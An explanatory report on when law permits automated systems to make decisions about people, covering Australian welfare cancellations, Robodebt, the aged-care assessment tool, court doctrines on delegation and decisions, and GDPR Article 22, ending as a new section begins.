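# How regulators determine whether an automated system may decide, and what supervising outcomes can miss

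## What it means for a system to be permitted to decide

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make, recommend or prepare decisions about people. The software may follow fixed rules, such as a formula for calculating a payment, or rely on a statistical or language model. Public agencies use such systems to run welfare programmes, and companies use them to assess credit and manage accounts. The practice is older than the current wave of AI, and Australian agencies have had an official guide to it since 2007. Whether a system had permission to decide is a separate question from whether its results are accurate and fair, and answering it requires different evidence. Most argument about these systems concerns accuracy and fairness.

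Four cases show the range. A computer system cancels an Australian job seeker's income support, and the job seeker must wait four weeks and claim again. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) counts 964 people who lost payments this way after the law changed in April 2022. A bank employee turns down a loan after reading an AI system's assessment of the applicant's creditworthiness, an example from *Discrimination, intelligence artificielle et decisions algorithmiques* (2025). Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that selects claims for Universal Credit, a state benefit, for review. The department says in IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) that staff will make all the decisions. In the fourth case, a platform's software closes a user's account with no employee involved.

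### From guiding an official to carrying out a decision

Official lists of the forms of automation are similar. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), from the office that drafts Australia's federal legislation, and the Australian Parliament's *Automated decision-making*, a Senate committee chapter, both cover a range from modest help to full replacement of the official. Software can gather facts, for instance by matching data from two agencies, or guide an official through the relevant facts, law and policy. It can also write a summary or preliminary assessment, recommend a result, or make the decision.

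Neither list includes the next step, which is carrying out the decision, such as by stopping the payment or closing the account. That step should be listed separately because, although it is harmless enough for software to carry out a person's decision, software can also take an action that nobody decided on.

In the loan case the system makes a recommendation, and the decision is partly automated. If the bank let the score reject applicants with no employee involved, the same software would be deciding. In the account case the system both makes the decision and carries it out. The Universal Credit model makes a preliminary assessment, since someone still has to look at the claim. But OPC includes "deciding whether to commence an investigation" among its examples of decisions that call for judgement, so choosing whom to check may itself count as a decision, even if it doesn't immediately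 change anyone's benefit. The benefit case is not mere execution, even though an official made a finding and the computer did the rest.

Permission usually applies to one of these forms and seldom to the software itself. *AllotNet* (2026) describes a tool for ranking households for humanitarian aid. Under its rule, the system may build a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own." *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a similar rule in Canada's federal directive on automated decisions, which requires a human to make the final decision wherever a system falls in the two highest impact levels.

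A person's involvement in the process does not determine which form is in use. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* describes an Australian aged-care tool that classified each person's eligibility for funding from data that human assessors collected. The assessors could not override the tool's classification.

### Four questions in order

A regulator looking at any of these cases has to ask whether there was a decision, who or what made it, whether a legal power or an exemption allowed that, and whether the organisation met the conditions that came with the permission. The order matters because a regulator can't check whether the law allowed a decision before knowing what the decision was and who or what made it.

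Whether an automated decision needs a power or an exemption depends on who is making it. A public body needs a legal power for what it does to people, and OPC holds that a system which itself makes an administrative decision under legislation needs express legislative authority. A company doesn't need a statute to make a decision such as refusing a loan, so the question is whether a prohibition applies and, if so, whether an exemption lifts it. The best-known prohibition is Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, connects Article 22 to an €825 million fine on Uber.

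The benefit case illustrates these questions. Australian job seekers must complete set tasks, such as job searches and appointments, to keep their payments. Those who repeatedly fail to do so enter a "Penalty Zone", where a third failure can end the payment. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets this policy, and an agency called Services Australia runs the payments. Until April 2022, the statute provided that the department's Secretary "must" impose the penalty if an official found persistent failure and no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", giving the Secretary a choice, but the computer system continued to operate as before.

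Under the old wording, an official decided only whether the job seeker had a reasonable excuse, and the penalty followed. The new wording added a second decision, whether cancellation was the appropriate response in that person's circumstances. Changing one word in the statute therefore turned the computer's last step from carrying out a decision into making one, although the step itself worked exactly as before.

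An official judged the excuse and recorded the failure, and the system then cancelled the payment. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that officials never went on to consider whether to cancel. One can say that the system decided or, more strictly, that nobody made the decision Parliament had asked for. Anyone checking the file only for a human step would still have found one immediately before each cancellation.

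The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making Better Practice Guide* (2025) tells agencies that they need legal authority both to make a decision and to automate it. Social security law appeared to provide both. It contained a power to cancel and a general clause allowing the Secretary to arrange for computer programs to make decisions, which then count as the Secretary's own. How far such a clause covers decisions involving discretion is contested in public law.

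The agencies failed to meet the conditions. The word "may" required them to consider the job seeker's circumstances, and neither the officials nor the automated system did so. The same Act also required the Secretary to draw up a Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards covering matters such as natural justice and freedom from bias, but three years later none existed. The Ombudsman concluded that both agencies had acted "contrary to law".

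A lawyer might prefer to treat the fault as one of power, because the statute does not allow a cancellation without any weighing of circumstances. The result is the same. Separating power from conditions makes it clearer what evidence is needed, since the power can be read in the statute, but compliance with the conditions can be checked only in records of what happened to particular people.

Those records may not exist. In *A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Andrews (2022) asks whether an agency can trace a process and its outcome back to a legislative or delegated authority, which Andrews calls "traceability of authority", and says that many government systems produce outputs without recording the rules behind them. After the cancellations came to light, an outside review examined whether the rules coded into DEWR's system could be traced to law and policy,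 and found that the system's logic had diverged from both. But the review did not examine human decision-making or the systems at Services Australia, according to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025). A review with that scope can establish what the code did, but not whether an official considered a job seeker's circumstances, which the law had begun to require.

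### Right but unauthorised, authorised but wrong

The Commonwealth Ombudsman split the inquiry into two reports, the first on whether the cancellations were lawful and the second on whether the process was fair and reasonable. These are different questions. Some of the 964 people would presumably have lost their payments even if an official had considered their circumstances. For others, cancellation made no sense. Parliament's own papers gave the example of a job seeker who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

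| | The outcome is right | The outcome is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The decision is authorised** | A system with an express legal power applies a statutory formula and pays the correct rate | A caseworker with full authority refuses an eligible person because the records are out of date |
| **The decision is unauthorised** | The system cancels the payment of someone whom an official, after weighing the circumstances, would also have cut off | The system cancels the payment of someone who missed a morning appointment and came in later that day |

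The lower left cell is the one people dispute. They ask what the person has lost if the outcome is right. The objection has some force, because machines do sometimes decide better. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) points to evidence that algorithms may make better bail decisions than biased or inattentive judges, so insisting on human authority there may lead to more mistakes.

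Two recent works tie permission to decide to legitimacy. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for decisions made within the state, because a government that coerces people also owes them lawful procedure and reasons. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) goes further and describes a "Non-Delegable Core" of governing decisions that are legitimate only if a human exercises authority in the act of deciding. It bases this on accountability, since a system cannot bear responsibility, however good its output. The claim covers only those decisions, and it is hard to see how it would apply to a payment formula.

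According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide, when a decision involves discretion, the decision-maker decides how much weight each circumstance deserves. If so, there is no correct answer to check the result against. Because nobody weighed the circumstances in an automated cancellation, anyone who calls it "right" is guessing what a decision-maker would have concluded.

The rows and columns are not fully independent. In a discussion of officials who rely on AI, Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that English courts will strike down a decision if the authority lacked information so central that its absence makes the decision irrational. A bad enough error can therefore move a decision from the top row to the bottom. Most errors don't change the row, so a regulator who studies error rates is sorting decisions by column and learns little about which row they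 belong in.

### Overseeing a system and controlling it

Laws and standards often call for "human oversight" without distinguishing it from control. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, separate the two. Control happens before or during operation, as part of running the system, to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, to find failures, repair them, or give managers a reason to avoid the next one. Oversight can prevent harm only when it leads to control, as when an alarm detects an anomaly and someone then stops the machine.

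Control requires either limits defined in advance or a person judging in real time what to allow. Oversight requires a way to detect failures and, if it is to repair anything, a way to reverse the harm. In the benefit case, the Ombudsman's investigation was oversight, while the Secretary's order of July 2024 to pause the cancellations was control. Control also depends heavily on how the limits are defined. The order covered cancellations under one section of the Act, and 45 more job seekers then lost payments automatically under another.

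It is not always clear whether a person oversees an automated system or is one of its controls. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end, which can be described either way. The same is true of the bank employee who reads the credit score. Since the bank can choose either description, a regulator does better to find out what the employee is able to do.

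This report uses two terms that build on the paper's but do not match them exactly. Outcome supervision, a form of oversight, means checking decisions after they are made, through statistics, samples, complaints or audits. Structural control means rules or technical limits, fixed before any case arises, on who or what can make a decision take effect. It is broader than control in Manheim and Homewood's sense because it includes legal rules, which they would class as governance.

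In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) argues that supervising outcomes can do very little without structural control. Designers and managers decide what the system optimises, which data it uses and how it trades one aim against another long before an official sees a result. Many troubling results come from a system that is working as designed. In those cases, a reviewer who looks for malfunctions will find none, and correcting a single result leaves the design unchanged. Santoro calls the faith in such review the "oversight fallacy" and proposes guardrails, set in advance, on objectives, data, when a system may act without a person, and when its operators must retrain it or shut it down.

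Santoro's main illustration is an imaginary city, so the article offers a thesis to test more than evidence for one. The benefit case partly supports the thesis, because the cancellation was built into the software before any official opened a file, and the agencies' own quality checks missed the problem. But the design matched the statute on this point when the system was built, and became wrong when the statute changed. A guardrail written in 2018 would have gone out of date in the same way unless somebody kept checking it. Santoro accepts that guardrails do not replace oversight. Reviewing many results together might expose a design choice that no single case reveals. If so, the thesis applies to an official who signs off one file at a time, but much less to a regulator with access to the whole caseload.

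### Who does the asking

No single body asks all four questions about every system. Data protection authorities have the widest reach, since nearly every decision about a person uses personal data. Australia's is the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC). Such authorities can often take enforcement action. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) lists a temporary Italian ban on ChatGPT in 2023, and enforcement notices and fines against the facial recognition company Clearview AI. Financial supervisors license lenders and can demand documents from them, so they are the natural regulators for the loan case. Australia's financial supervisor has warned that opaque credit scoring makes it hard for applicants to challenge the result, according to evidence in the Australian Parliament's chapter.

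Some governments have not yet given these bodies a dedicated law to apply. New Zealand has no overarching law on automated decisions by government, as the New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026) notes. Legal Futures' *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects* reports that the Law Commission for England and Wales considers judicial review, the ordinary means of challenging a public body in court, "not well-suited" to such decisions.

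An ombudsman investigates complaints about public bodies and can also open an inquiry without one, but can only recommend a remedy. *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025) reports that both agencies in the benefit case accepted the Commonwealth Ombudsman's seven recommendations. One was that the Secretary, who still had the power to decide whether to keep the cancellations switched off, should not resume them until the department had systems in place to make them lawful.

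## When a public official's power can be exercised by a machine

A public body needs a legal power for what it does to people, so an official who stops a payment or demands repayment of a debt must be able to name the provision that allows it. That provision normally states who may act and in what circumstances, and it either fixes the result or leaves the official a choice. Australia's social security law gives most of its powers to "the Secretary", the head of a government department, who cannot read every claim. Courts therefore had to decide who may act for such an official long before the same question arose about computers.

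### Standing in for the person the statute names

Courts presume that an official may not delegate a statutory power, because Parliament chose that office-holder to exercise it, unless the statute allows delegation expressly or by implication. Many modern statutes do allow it, and the delegate then uses their own judgement in the case.

Ministers can also have officials exercise their powers under the Carltona principle, named after an English wartime case, *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943). A civil servant had signed the order requisitioning a food company's factory, and the company objected that the commissioners named in the regulations had never considered the matter. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have far too many functions to attend to personally, so an official's decision is constitutionally the minister's own, and the minister answers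 for it to Parliament. Australia's High Court accepted similar reasoning in 1983, when it let a Deputy Commissioner of Taxation act through an authorised officer.

The practical half of Lord Greene's argument applies well to software, since no department could process millions of claims by hand, but the other half is a poor fit. In Carltona, someone had considered whether to take the factory, and the dispute was over whether that person's thinking could count as the minister's. A minister can choose an official for seniority, instruct them and discipline them, but can't do any of this with a payment system. Carltona therefore probably covers only people, and legislatures have acted as if it does. Britain's Social Security Act 1998, for example, provides separately for decisions made by an officer and decisions made by a computer for whose operation an officer is responsible.

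Under the rule against fettering discretion, an agency may adopt a policy but may not apply it so rigidly that an unusual case can never change the result. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), Lord Reid's test was whether the authority remained willing to listen to "anyone with something new to say". In the Australian case *Green v Daniels* (1977), the department refused unemployment benefit to a school leaver in Tasmania because its policy was not to pay school leavers until the summer holidays ended. Justice Stephen of the High Court held that the Act required the department to consider whether this particular claimant was unemployed and looking for work.

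No computer took part in that refusal, but software that runs on fixed rules would repeat it in every case. A fact cannot change the result if the form has no field for it, however relevant it is. *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), a consultation paper from the Attorney-General's Department, lists identical treatment of similar cases among the benefits of automation and inflexible application of fixed criteria among the risks. These are the same property, and whether it helps or harms depends on whether the statute calls for a rule or a judgement. A language model that reads a claimant's letter might do better, since it can respond to a circumstance its designers never listed. That would weaken the objection about fettering but not the one about delegation, because the model is still not the person Parliament named.

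An investigation in New South Wales applied these older doctrines to a working system. Under the law, the state's revenue agency "may" order a bank to hand over money from the account of someone with unpaid fines. From 2016 the agency's software chose the debtors and issued the orders with no employee involved. Barristers advising the state Ombudsman concluded that this use of the power was unlawful because nobody with authority had exercised the discretion. By then the agency had added an employee who approved the orders in batches, but the barristers doubted that this was enough. Miller (2023), writing as Ombudsman in *A New ‘Machinery of Government’?*, likewise starts from established principles of administrative law and asks how they apply to automated decisions.

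### What section 6A authorises

The New South Wales agency had no statute allowing a computer to decide, but federal social security law has allowed it since 2001. Under section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, the Secretary may arrange for computer programs to be used, "under the Secretary's control", for any purpose for which the Secretary may make decisions under social security law. A decision made by the program counts as the Secretary's decision.

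The clause removes the problem of delegation because the Secretary doesn't have to show that a program is a kind of official. A claimant can appeal against the result as if the Secretary had reached it personally. Parliament has added similar clauses to other Acts one at a time. The Attorney-General's Department found 46 pieces of primary legislation that authorise automated decisions, in fields including migration, biosecurity and veterans' entitlements. Some only grant the authority, while others add safeguards.

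It is much less clear whether section 6A covers discretionary decisions, though its wording does not exclude them. On a broad reading, the program's output is the Secretary's decision, whatever kind of decision the Act calls for and however the program arrived at it. On a narrow reading, the program may do only what the Secretary could lawfully do, and the Secretary could not lawfully cancel a payment without weighing the person's circumstances. Either reading allows a program to calculate a payment by formula, but only the broad one allows a program to cancel payments under a discretionary provision, one containing the word "may".

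Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman finds cancellation of income support payments under Target Compliance Framework* identifies the power to cancel job seekers' payments as section 42AF(2), which is in the same Act as section 6A. The Commonwealth Ombudsman still found the cancellations unlawful. This supports the narrow reading, although an ombudsman's finding does not bind a court.

If "under the Secretary's control" is a real condition, the Secretary presumably has to know what the program does and be able to change it. It seems doubtful that a program was under the Secretary's control when it kept applying repealed law for more than two years, even though the department owned it and could have switched it off at any time.

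### Whether a decision needs somebody to have thought about it

Section 6A declares that the computer's result is the Secretary's decision, which also avoids a question that divided the Federal Court in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Pintarich owed income tax and a large interest charge on it, and had asked the Tax Office to waive the interest. In December 2014 the Office sent a letter offering to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, described as inclusive of interest, by the end of January. Pintarich paid, but the Office later said that it had never waived the interest and that Pintarich still owed it. An officer had typed some details into a template for bulk letters and had not read the finished letter before it went out.

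Two of the three judges, Moshinsky and Derrington, held that the Office had made no decision to waive the interest. They followed an earlier case in requiring both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. The letter was an outward act, but the officer had not concluded that the interest should be waived, so the letter did not bind the Office.

Justice Kerr dissented, writing that the legal conception of a decision "cannot be static", because technology has changed how agencies decide, and some decisions now involve no human thought. An officer with authority had started the process that produced the letter, it went out in the Deputy Commissioner's name, and anyone receiving it would have taken it for a decision. Kerr thought it would undermine administrative law if an agency could issue such a letter and later disown it by proving that nobody had meant it.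 The High Court refused leave to appeal, so the majority's view stands.

The majority and Kerr disagree over whether "decision" refers to what happened in an official's mind or to what the state told the citizen. The majority's view is stronger on the narrow facts, since an officer held the power to waive interest and had not used it. As a general rule, though, it produces odd results. Here it let an agency escape a promise. Applied to an automated penalty with no clause like section 6A behind it, the same test would mean that the agency had imposed no penalty, which helps the citizen. But Australia's main statute on judicial review lets people challenge "decisions", so that citizen might first have to argue about whether there was a decision to challenge. Kerr's approach avoids this problem but holds agencies to letters they sent by mistake.

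After *Pintarich*, the first thing for a regulator to check is whether a statute deems the computer's output to be somebody's decision. If one does, whether a decision exists no longer depends on a mental process. If none does, the regulator needs a record that an official actually reached a conclusion, and a letter with a name at the bottom is not enough.

### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian scheme that raised debts against current and former welfare recipients between 2015 and 2019. NACC (2026), a National Anti-Corruption Commission report on six people whom a Royal Commission had referred to it, traces the scheme to a proposal called the "PAYG Clean Up", named after the Australian system for withholding tax from wages. The scheme's legal fault was in how it calculated debts, though people often cite it as the main example of a computer deciding without permission.

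Australian unemployment payments depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. The tax authority held only annual totals from employers. In its main automated form, launched in 2016, the scheme used the totals as follows:

1. A computer compared the employer's annual figure with the sum of what the person had reported to the welfare agency, fortnight by fortnight.
2. If the figures differed, the agency wrote to the person, asking them to confirm the employer's figure or correct it online. That could mean finding payslips several years old.
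3. If the person did not reply, or confirmed the total without breaking it down, the system divided it evenly across the fortnights in which the employer said the person had worked.
4. The system recalculated each fortnight's benefit from the averaged earnings, and the agency demanded the difference as a debt.

Suppose, with simplified figures, that a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100. A casual shop worker earns $1,200 a fortnight from July to December and claims nothing. From January to June the shop has no shifts to offer, so the worker claims the benefit and truthfully reports no earnings. The shop keeps the worker on its books and reports a single job lasting the whole year.

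| | July to December (13 fortnights) | January to June (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | $1,200 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | $600 | $600 |
| Benefit the worker received | None claimed | $500 |
| Benefit recalculated from the average | Not applicable | $250 |

The annual total is 13 × $1,200 = $15,600, and dividing it by 26 gives $600. On earnings of $600 the benefit would be $500 − 0.5 × ($600 − $100) = $250. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of $250 in each of 13 fortnights and raises a debt of $3,250, although the true debt is zero. Averaging is reliable only for people who earned the same amount every fortnight, and those who move in and out of unemployment are among the least likely to have done so.

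When the Federal Court approved the settlement of a class action in 2021, Justice Murphy said the government had unlawfully asserted about $1.76 billion in debts against some 433,000 people. The government had collected about $751 million of that from some 381,000 of them.

An earlier case, brought by former student Deanna Amato over a debt of about $2,750, had already exposed the legal fault. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that the demand was not valid. The Act tied entitlement to income in particular fortnights. An annual average is not evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight, so the agency had no proper basis for concluding that Amato owed the money. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had warned in late 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. In July 2023 the Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism,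 neither fair nor legal".

Section 6A, which was in force for the whole life of the scheme, lets a program make decisions that the Secretary may make. That did not make the demands lawful, because the Secretary had no power to demand money that a person did not owe, so the program had no such power either. In the scheme's first phase, in 2015, employees also raised debts by averaging, and those debts had the same defect. Parliament could have made the demands lawful only by changing how the Act measured income, which would have been a change to welfare policy and would have needed to be justified as one.

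Automation still mattered. Before the online system, the agency had investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year, and staff often asked employers for the missing details. The new system sent about 20,000 letters a week and left the recipients to find the evidence. A few hundred employees applying a bad rule would have done less damage, and some of them might have objected.

The Royal Commission into Robodebt made two recommendations on automation, which the Attorney-General's Department sets out. In Recommendation 17.1, the Commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated services, with a clear path to review, plain-language explanations on departmental websites, and business rules and algorithms open to independent experts. In Recommendation 17.2, it asked the government to consider a body with power to monitor and audit automated decisions. These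 measures would make an unlawful rule easier to find. They might not have stopped Robodebt quickly, since newspapers were explaining the averaging problem by early 2017 and the practice went on until late 2019. It ended because litigants enforced ordinary statute law. Fraser and Stardust (2025) interviewed Australian public interest litigators, one of whom described such cases as legal "retrofitting". They adopt the term and expect accountability to depend partly on these cases while new regulation faces political resistance.

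### The case for express authority

The government wants more clauses like section 6A, even though such a clause could not have saved Robodebt. Its first reason is legal certainty. An agency that automates without a clause risks ending up like the New South Wales revenue agency, or facing an argument like the one in *Pintarich* over every letter it sends. A clause also needs Parliament's approval, so Parliament can refuse the power or attach conditions. The Attorney-General's Department wants a framework that gives clear authority and requires lawful use and safeguards. It cites a 2024 Act on a register of text-message senders as a recent model with fuller protections.

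The department also makes a practical argument, drawn from a 2004 report by the Administrative Review Council, an official advisory body. Welfare and tax law is complicated and changes often, staff turn over quickly, and people under pressure make mistakes, whereas well-built software can apply the rules faster and more consistently. This is a good argument for automating a rate calculation, but a much weaker one where the law requires a judgement, because Parliament then required more than consistency.

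OPC's guidance for agencies that want new legislation, updated in March 2026, separates decisions on objective criteria from those that call for judgement, such as whether someone is a fit and proper person, has made "reasonable efforts", or should receive a licence. It says an agency that wants to automate a decision of judgement should take advice from the Attorney-General's Department before asking for a draft. It also warns that Senate committees will ask whether the system might fetter a discretion by "inflexibly applying predetermined criteria". The guidance therefore treats discretion as a reason for caution but does not forbid automating it. It could not do so, because it describes itself as a starting point and not as official policy.

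OPC also expects each clause to nominate someone with ultimate responsibility for the automated decisions, usually a minister or the head of the agency. The Carltona principle also held the minister responsible, but it relied on an official actually considering the case. A nominated Secretary is responsible for hundreds of thousands of results that perhaps no one has considered. The nomination gives a court or regulator someone to hold to account, but it does not mean that anyone has exercised judgement in the individual case.

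### "Evaluative determinations" in disability support

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for Australians with disabilities. According to iTnews, a 2026 government bill to reform the scheme would allow computer systems to make "evaluative determinations". The bill's explanatory memorandum defines these as cases where someone exercises discretion, makes an evaluative judgement or forms a state of mind.

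Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objected that the bill would let a minister automate decisions that ordinarily rely on human judgement, in a field where people's most basic rights are at stake. He wanted much better safeguards against wrong or unlawful decisions and thought the bill would make automated NDIS decisions harder to review.

This objection is more fundamental than a complaint about error rates. When a clause lists the decisions that may be automated, a regulator can check whether a particular decision is on the list. That check is impossible if the clause covers every decision, including those that depend on a state of mind, because the agency then has permission to automate before anyone has looked at the system. Such a clause might also weaken the conditions attached to the power. If the law treats a program as capable of forming the required opinion, it becomes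 hard to argue that nobody formed one, which was the fault in the job seekers' cancellations.

Critics can overstate how much a broad clause permits. Even the broadest would not have authorised Robodebt's debts, because it would not have changed the rule for measuring income. Agencies would still have to apply the statutory criteria correctly and stay within the bounds of rationality. The main effect of a broad clause is to remove the requirement that a person consider the case. Breach of that requirement is one of the few faults that an outsider can establish without knowing what the right answer was.

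Parliament passed the reforms in August 2026, and the scheme's own page on the changes confirms that they are now law (NDIS, 2026). *Robodebt encore?* reports that they passed amid denials about automation and with dozens of members absent from the vote (Weisenberger, 2026). Bills can change on their way through Parliament, so a regulator has to work from the wording of the Act as passed, not the July explanatory memorandum.

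### The aged care tool that assessors could not override

In aged care, the law has already let software make the final decision. The tool mentioned earlier, the Integrated Assessment Tool, is the questionnaire and scoring system that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing made mandatory in November 2025 for older people seeking help at home. An algorithm uses the assessor's entries to assign one of eight funding levels (HelloCare, 2025). The department says this algorithm is a set of rules in the Aged Care Rules 2025, not artificial intelligence. A separate algorithm sets the person's priority in the queue.

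Assessors had expected to keep some control over the result. HelloCare reports that guidance issued to them in May 2025 still allowed them to accept or adjust it. Yet officials had chosen to remove the override a year earlier, in the run-up to the 2024–25 budget, according to Senate inquiry evidence reported in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for if an algorithm makes Support at Home decisions?* By the time of the inquiry, people had lodged 834 requests for internal review of the tool's classifications. Some had asked for a reassessment because their health was getting worse, and the tool had then placed them on a lower level of support.

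Sam Rae, the minister responsible, defended the tool in Parliament, saying that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input" but relies on it, and that it makes decisions accurate and consistent (The Weekly SOURCE, 2026). The algorithm does rely on assessors to fill in the questionnaire, but the complaint concerned what an assessor could do when a result looked wrong. The Inspector-General of Aged Care, Natalie Siegel-Brown, told senators she had "very grave concerns" about the missing override, according to SBS.

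The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on the tool on 26 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) gives the main finding as unreasonable administration. The Ombudsman noted that current law gives assessors no authority to replace the tool's decisions, which illustrates the critics' point about broad permission. In the job seekers' case, the Ombudsman could call the failure to weigh the circumstances unlawful because the statute required an official to do so. The aged-care law left no room for an official's judgement, so an assessor could be right that an outcome was clinically inappropriate and still have no breach to report.

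The investigation did not establish an error rate for the version of the tool in use. The department pointed to 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The case for an override does not depend on the error rate, since even a very accurate tool will assess some people whose circumstances its questions miss. But without an error rate, it is hard to judge how many people an override would help.

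### Where the proposals stand

The government was slow to treat assessors' inability to override the tool as the problem. In June 2026 the health minister, Mark Butler, announced a three-month review of the tool that did not cover human oversight of its decisions, Egan (2026) reports in *Human oversight not part of IAT review as Senator Ruston proposes new laws*. Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokesperson on aged care, then proposed a bill requiring the tool to "support, not replace" the professional judgement of assessors. The Senate passed it with support from Greens and independent senators, but it still had to pass the lower house, where the government has a majority. It had evidently not become law by late November, when a Senate committee's interim report again called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the algorithm, according to Yesil (2026) in *Australia Senate Demands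 Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*.

The Ombudsman asked for a legal power to substitute a decision whenever the outcome is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. The department "noted" this. EconoTimes reports that the government expects to open a narrower review route, for exceptional circumstances, in January 2027 and has commissioned an independent review of the algorithms, due in the first half of that year. A person who gets a slightly wrong result in an ordinary case may never be able to use the new route.

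Kate Chaney, an independent member of the lower house, wants one set of rules for the whole federal government. In *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), a statement issued with the bill on 7 September, she calls the aged care concession "damage control" that does nothing to prevent the same failure in another agency. According to OPAX's summary, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with specified exceptions, and would require a human override for high-risk systems. The Ombudsman would gain powers of review and audit. The bill would grant no new authority to automate, so an agency would need a clause in another Act and would also have to satisfy these limits. This answers the objection to broad clauses more directly than a list of safeguards would, because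 a general permission would no longer be enough to let a machine make a discretionary decision.

The bill's effect would depend largely on how wide its exceptions are. Chaney does not oppose automation. In a speech quoted in The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, she accepts that it can handle routine rules-based decisions faster and more consistently than people, leaving staff free for complex cases. OPAX records no progress since 7 September, when Chaney introduced the bill and opened its second reading. A private member's bill is unlikely to pass the lower house unless the government adopts it.

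The government's framework has been in preparation since at least November 2024, when the Attorney-General's Department opened its consultation. *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care as AI safety priorities* (Carolino, 2026) reports that it appeared again in July 2026 on a list of official priorities for AI safety, with the Attorney-General in charge. Chaney said in September that there was still no legislated framework, and the Ombudsman found in October that the aged care system met neither of the Royal Commission's recommendations on automation. Until a framework is in place, the existing clauses remain in force, each with the limits Parliament attached to it, and a regulator must first find out which one applies.

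## What data protection law allows machines to decide alone

A public body with a legal power to decide by computer may still break data protection law when it uses that power. In the European Union, Article 22 of the GDPR limits automated decisions by both public bodies and companies. For companies, it is often the main rule on whether software may decide. It gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision seriously affects them, with three exceptions.

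Rijo notes that a French law of 1978 barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing, and that an EU directive of 1995 turned this into a general right. The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, kept the right and added explicit references to profiling, the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things about a person, such as their health, reliability or ability to pay.

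### What Article 22 covers

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as SCHUFA after the credit agency involved, the Court of Justice of the EU set out three conditions that must all hold before Article 22 applies.

There must be a decision, a term the GDPR does not define. The Court reads it broadly because recital 71, in the GDPR's preamble, states that a decision "may include a measure". A decision therefore need not be a formal ruling, or even the last step in a process.

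The decision must also rest solely on automated processing. Meaningful human involvement takes it outside Article 22, but a token review does not.

Finally, the decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a "similarly significant" way. Cancelling a contract or refusing a social benefit has legal effects because it changes what someone is entitled to. Similar significance is harder to define, but recital 71 gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment with no human intervention.

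Closing a platform user's account with no employee involved probably meets all three conditions, since it ends a contract. Flags are harder to classify. If a benefits model flags a claim for an employee to read and payments continue in the meantime, the claimant may never notice. But if the agency suspends payments as soon as the flag appears, the flag has the same effect as an adverse decision, and it would be hard to argue that Article 22 does not cover it.

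### The three exceptions

An organisation may let software decide alone if the decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person concerned. The EU's data protection authorities said in 2017 guidelines that an automated decision is not necessary if an effective, less intrusive method exists. A lender that receives 10,000 applications a day, unlike one that receives ten, can argue that staff could not read them all in a reasonable time.

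The law of the EU or of a member state may also authorise the decision, and public bodies will normally need this exception. Recital 71 mentions the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as an example. The authorising law must also lay down suitable safeguards. Some of the Australian clauses that let a computer decide would fail this test because they grant the authority without safeguards. The Court also held that an authorising law cannot set aside the GDPR's general principles, such as accuracy and the requirement to collect no more data than necessary.

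The last exception is explicit consent. A lender can ask for it with a box on the application form, but the GDPR requires consent to be freely given. If applicants must tick the box to get a loan, their consent can be challenged. It is much easier to defend if they can choose to have an employee decide instead, even if that takes longer.

An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The Court requires a law that authorises automated decisions to provide for the same three rights, along with sound statistical methods and measures to reduce errors and prevent discrimination. All three rights apply after the software has decided, so someone who accepts a refusal, or doesn't realise that they can object, gets no human review.

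The GDPR sets a stricter rule for special categories of data, which include data about health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. A solely automated decision may use such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and with safeguards in both cases. An insurer therefore cannot rely on a contract alone to let software reject someone because of a medical record.

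### A ban or a right to object

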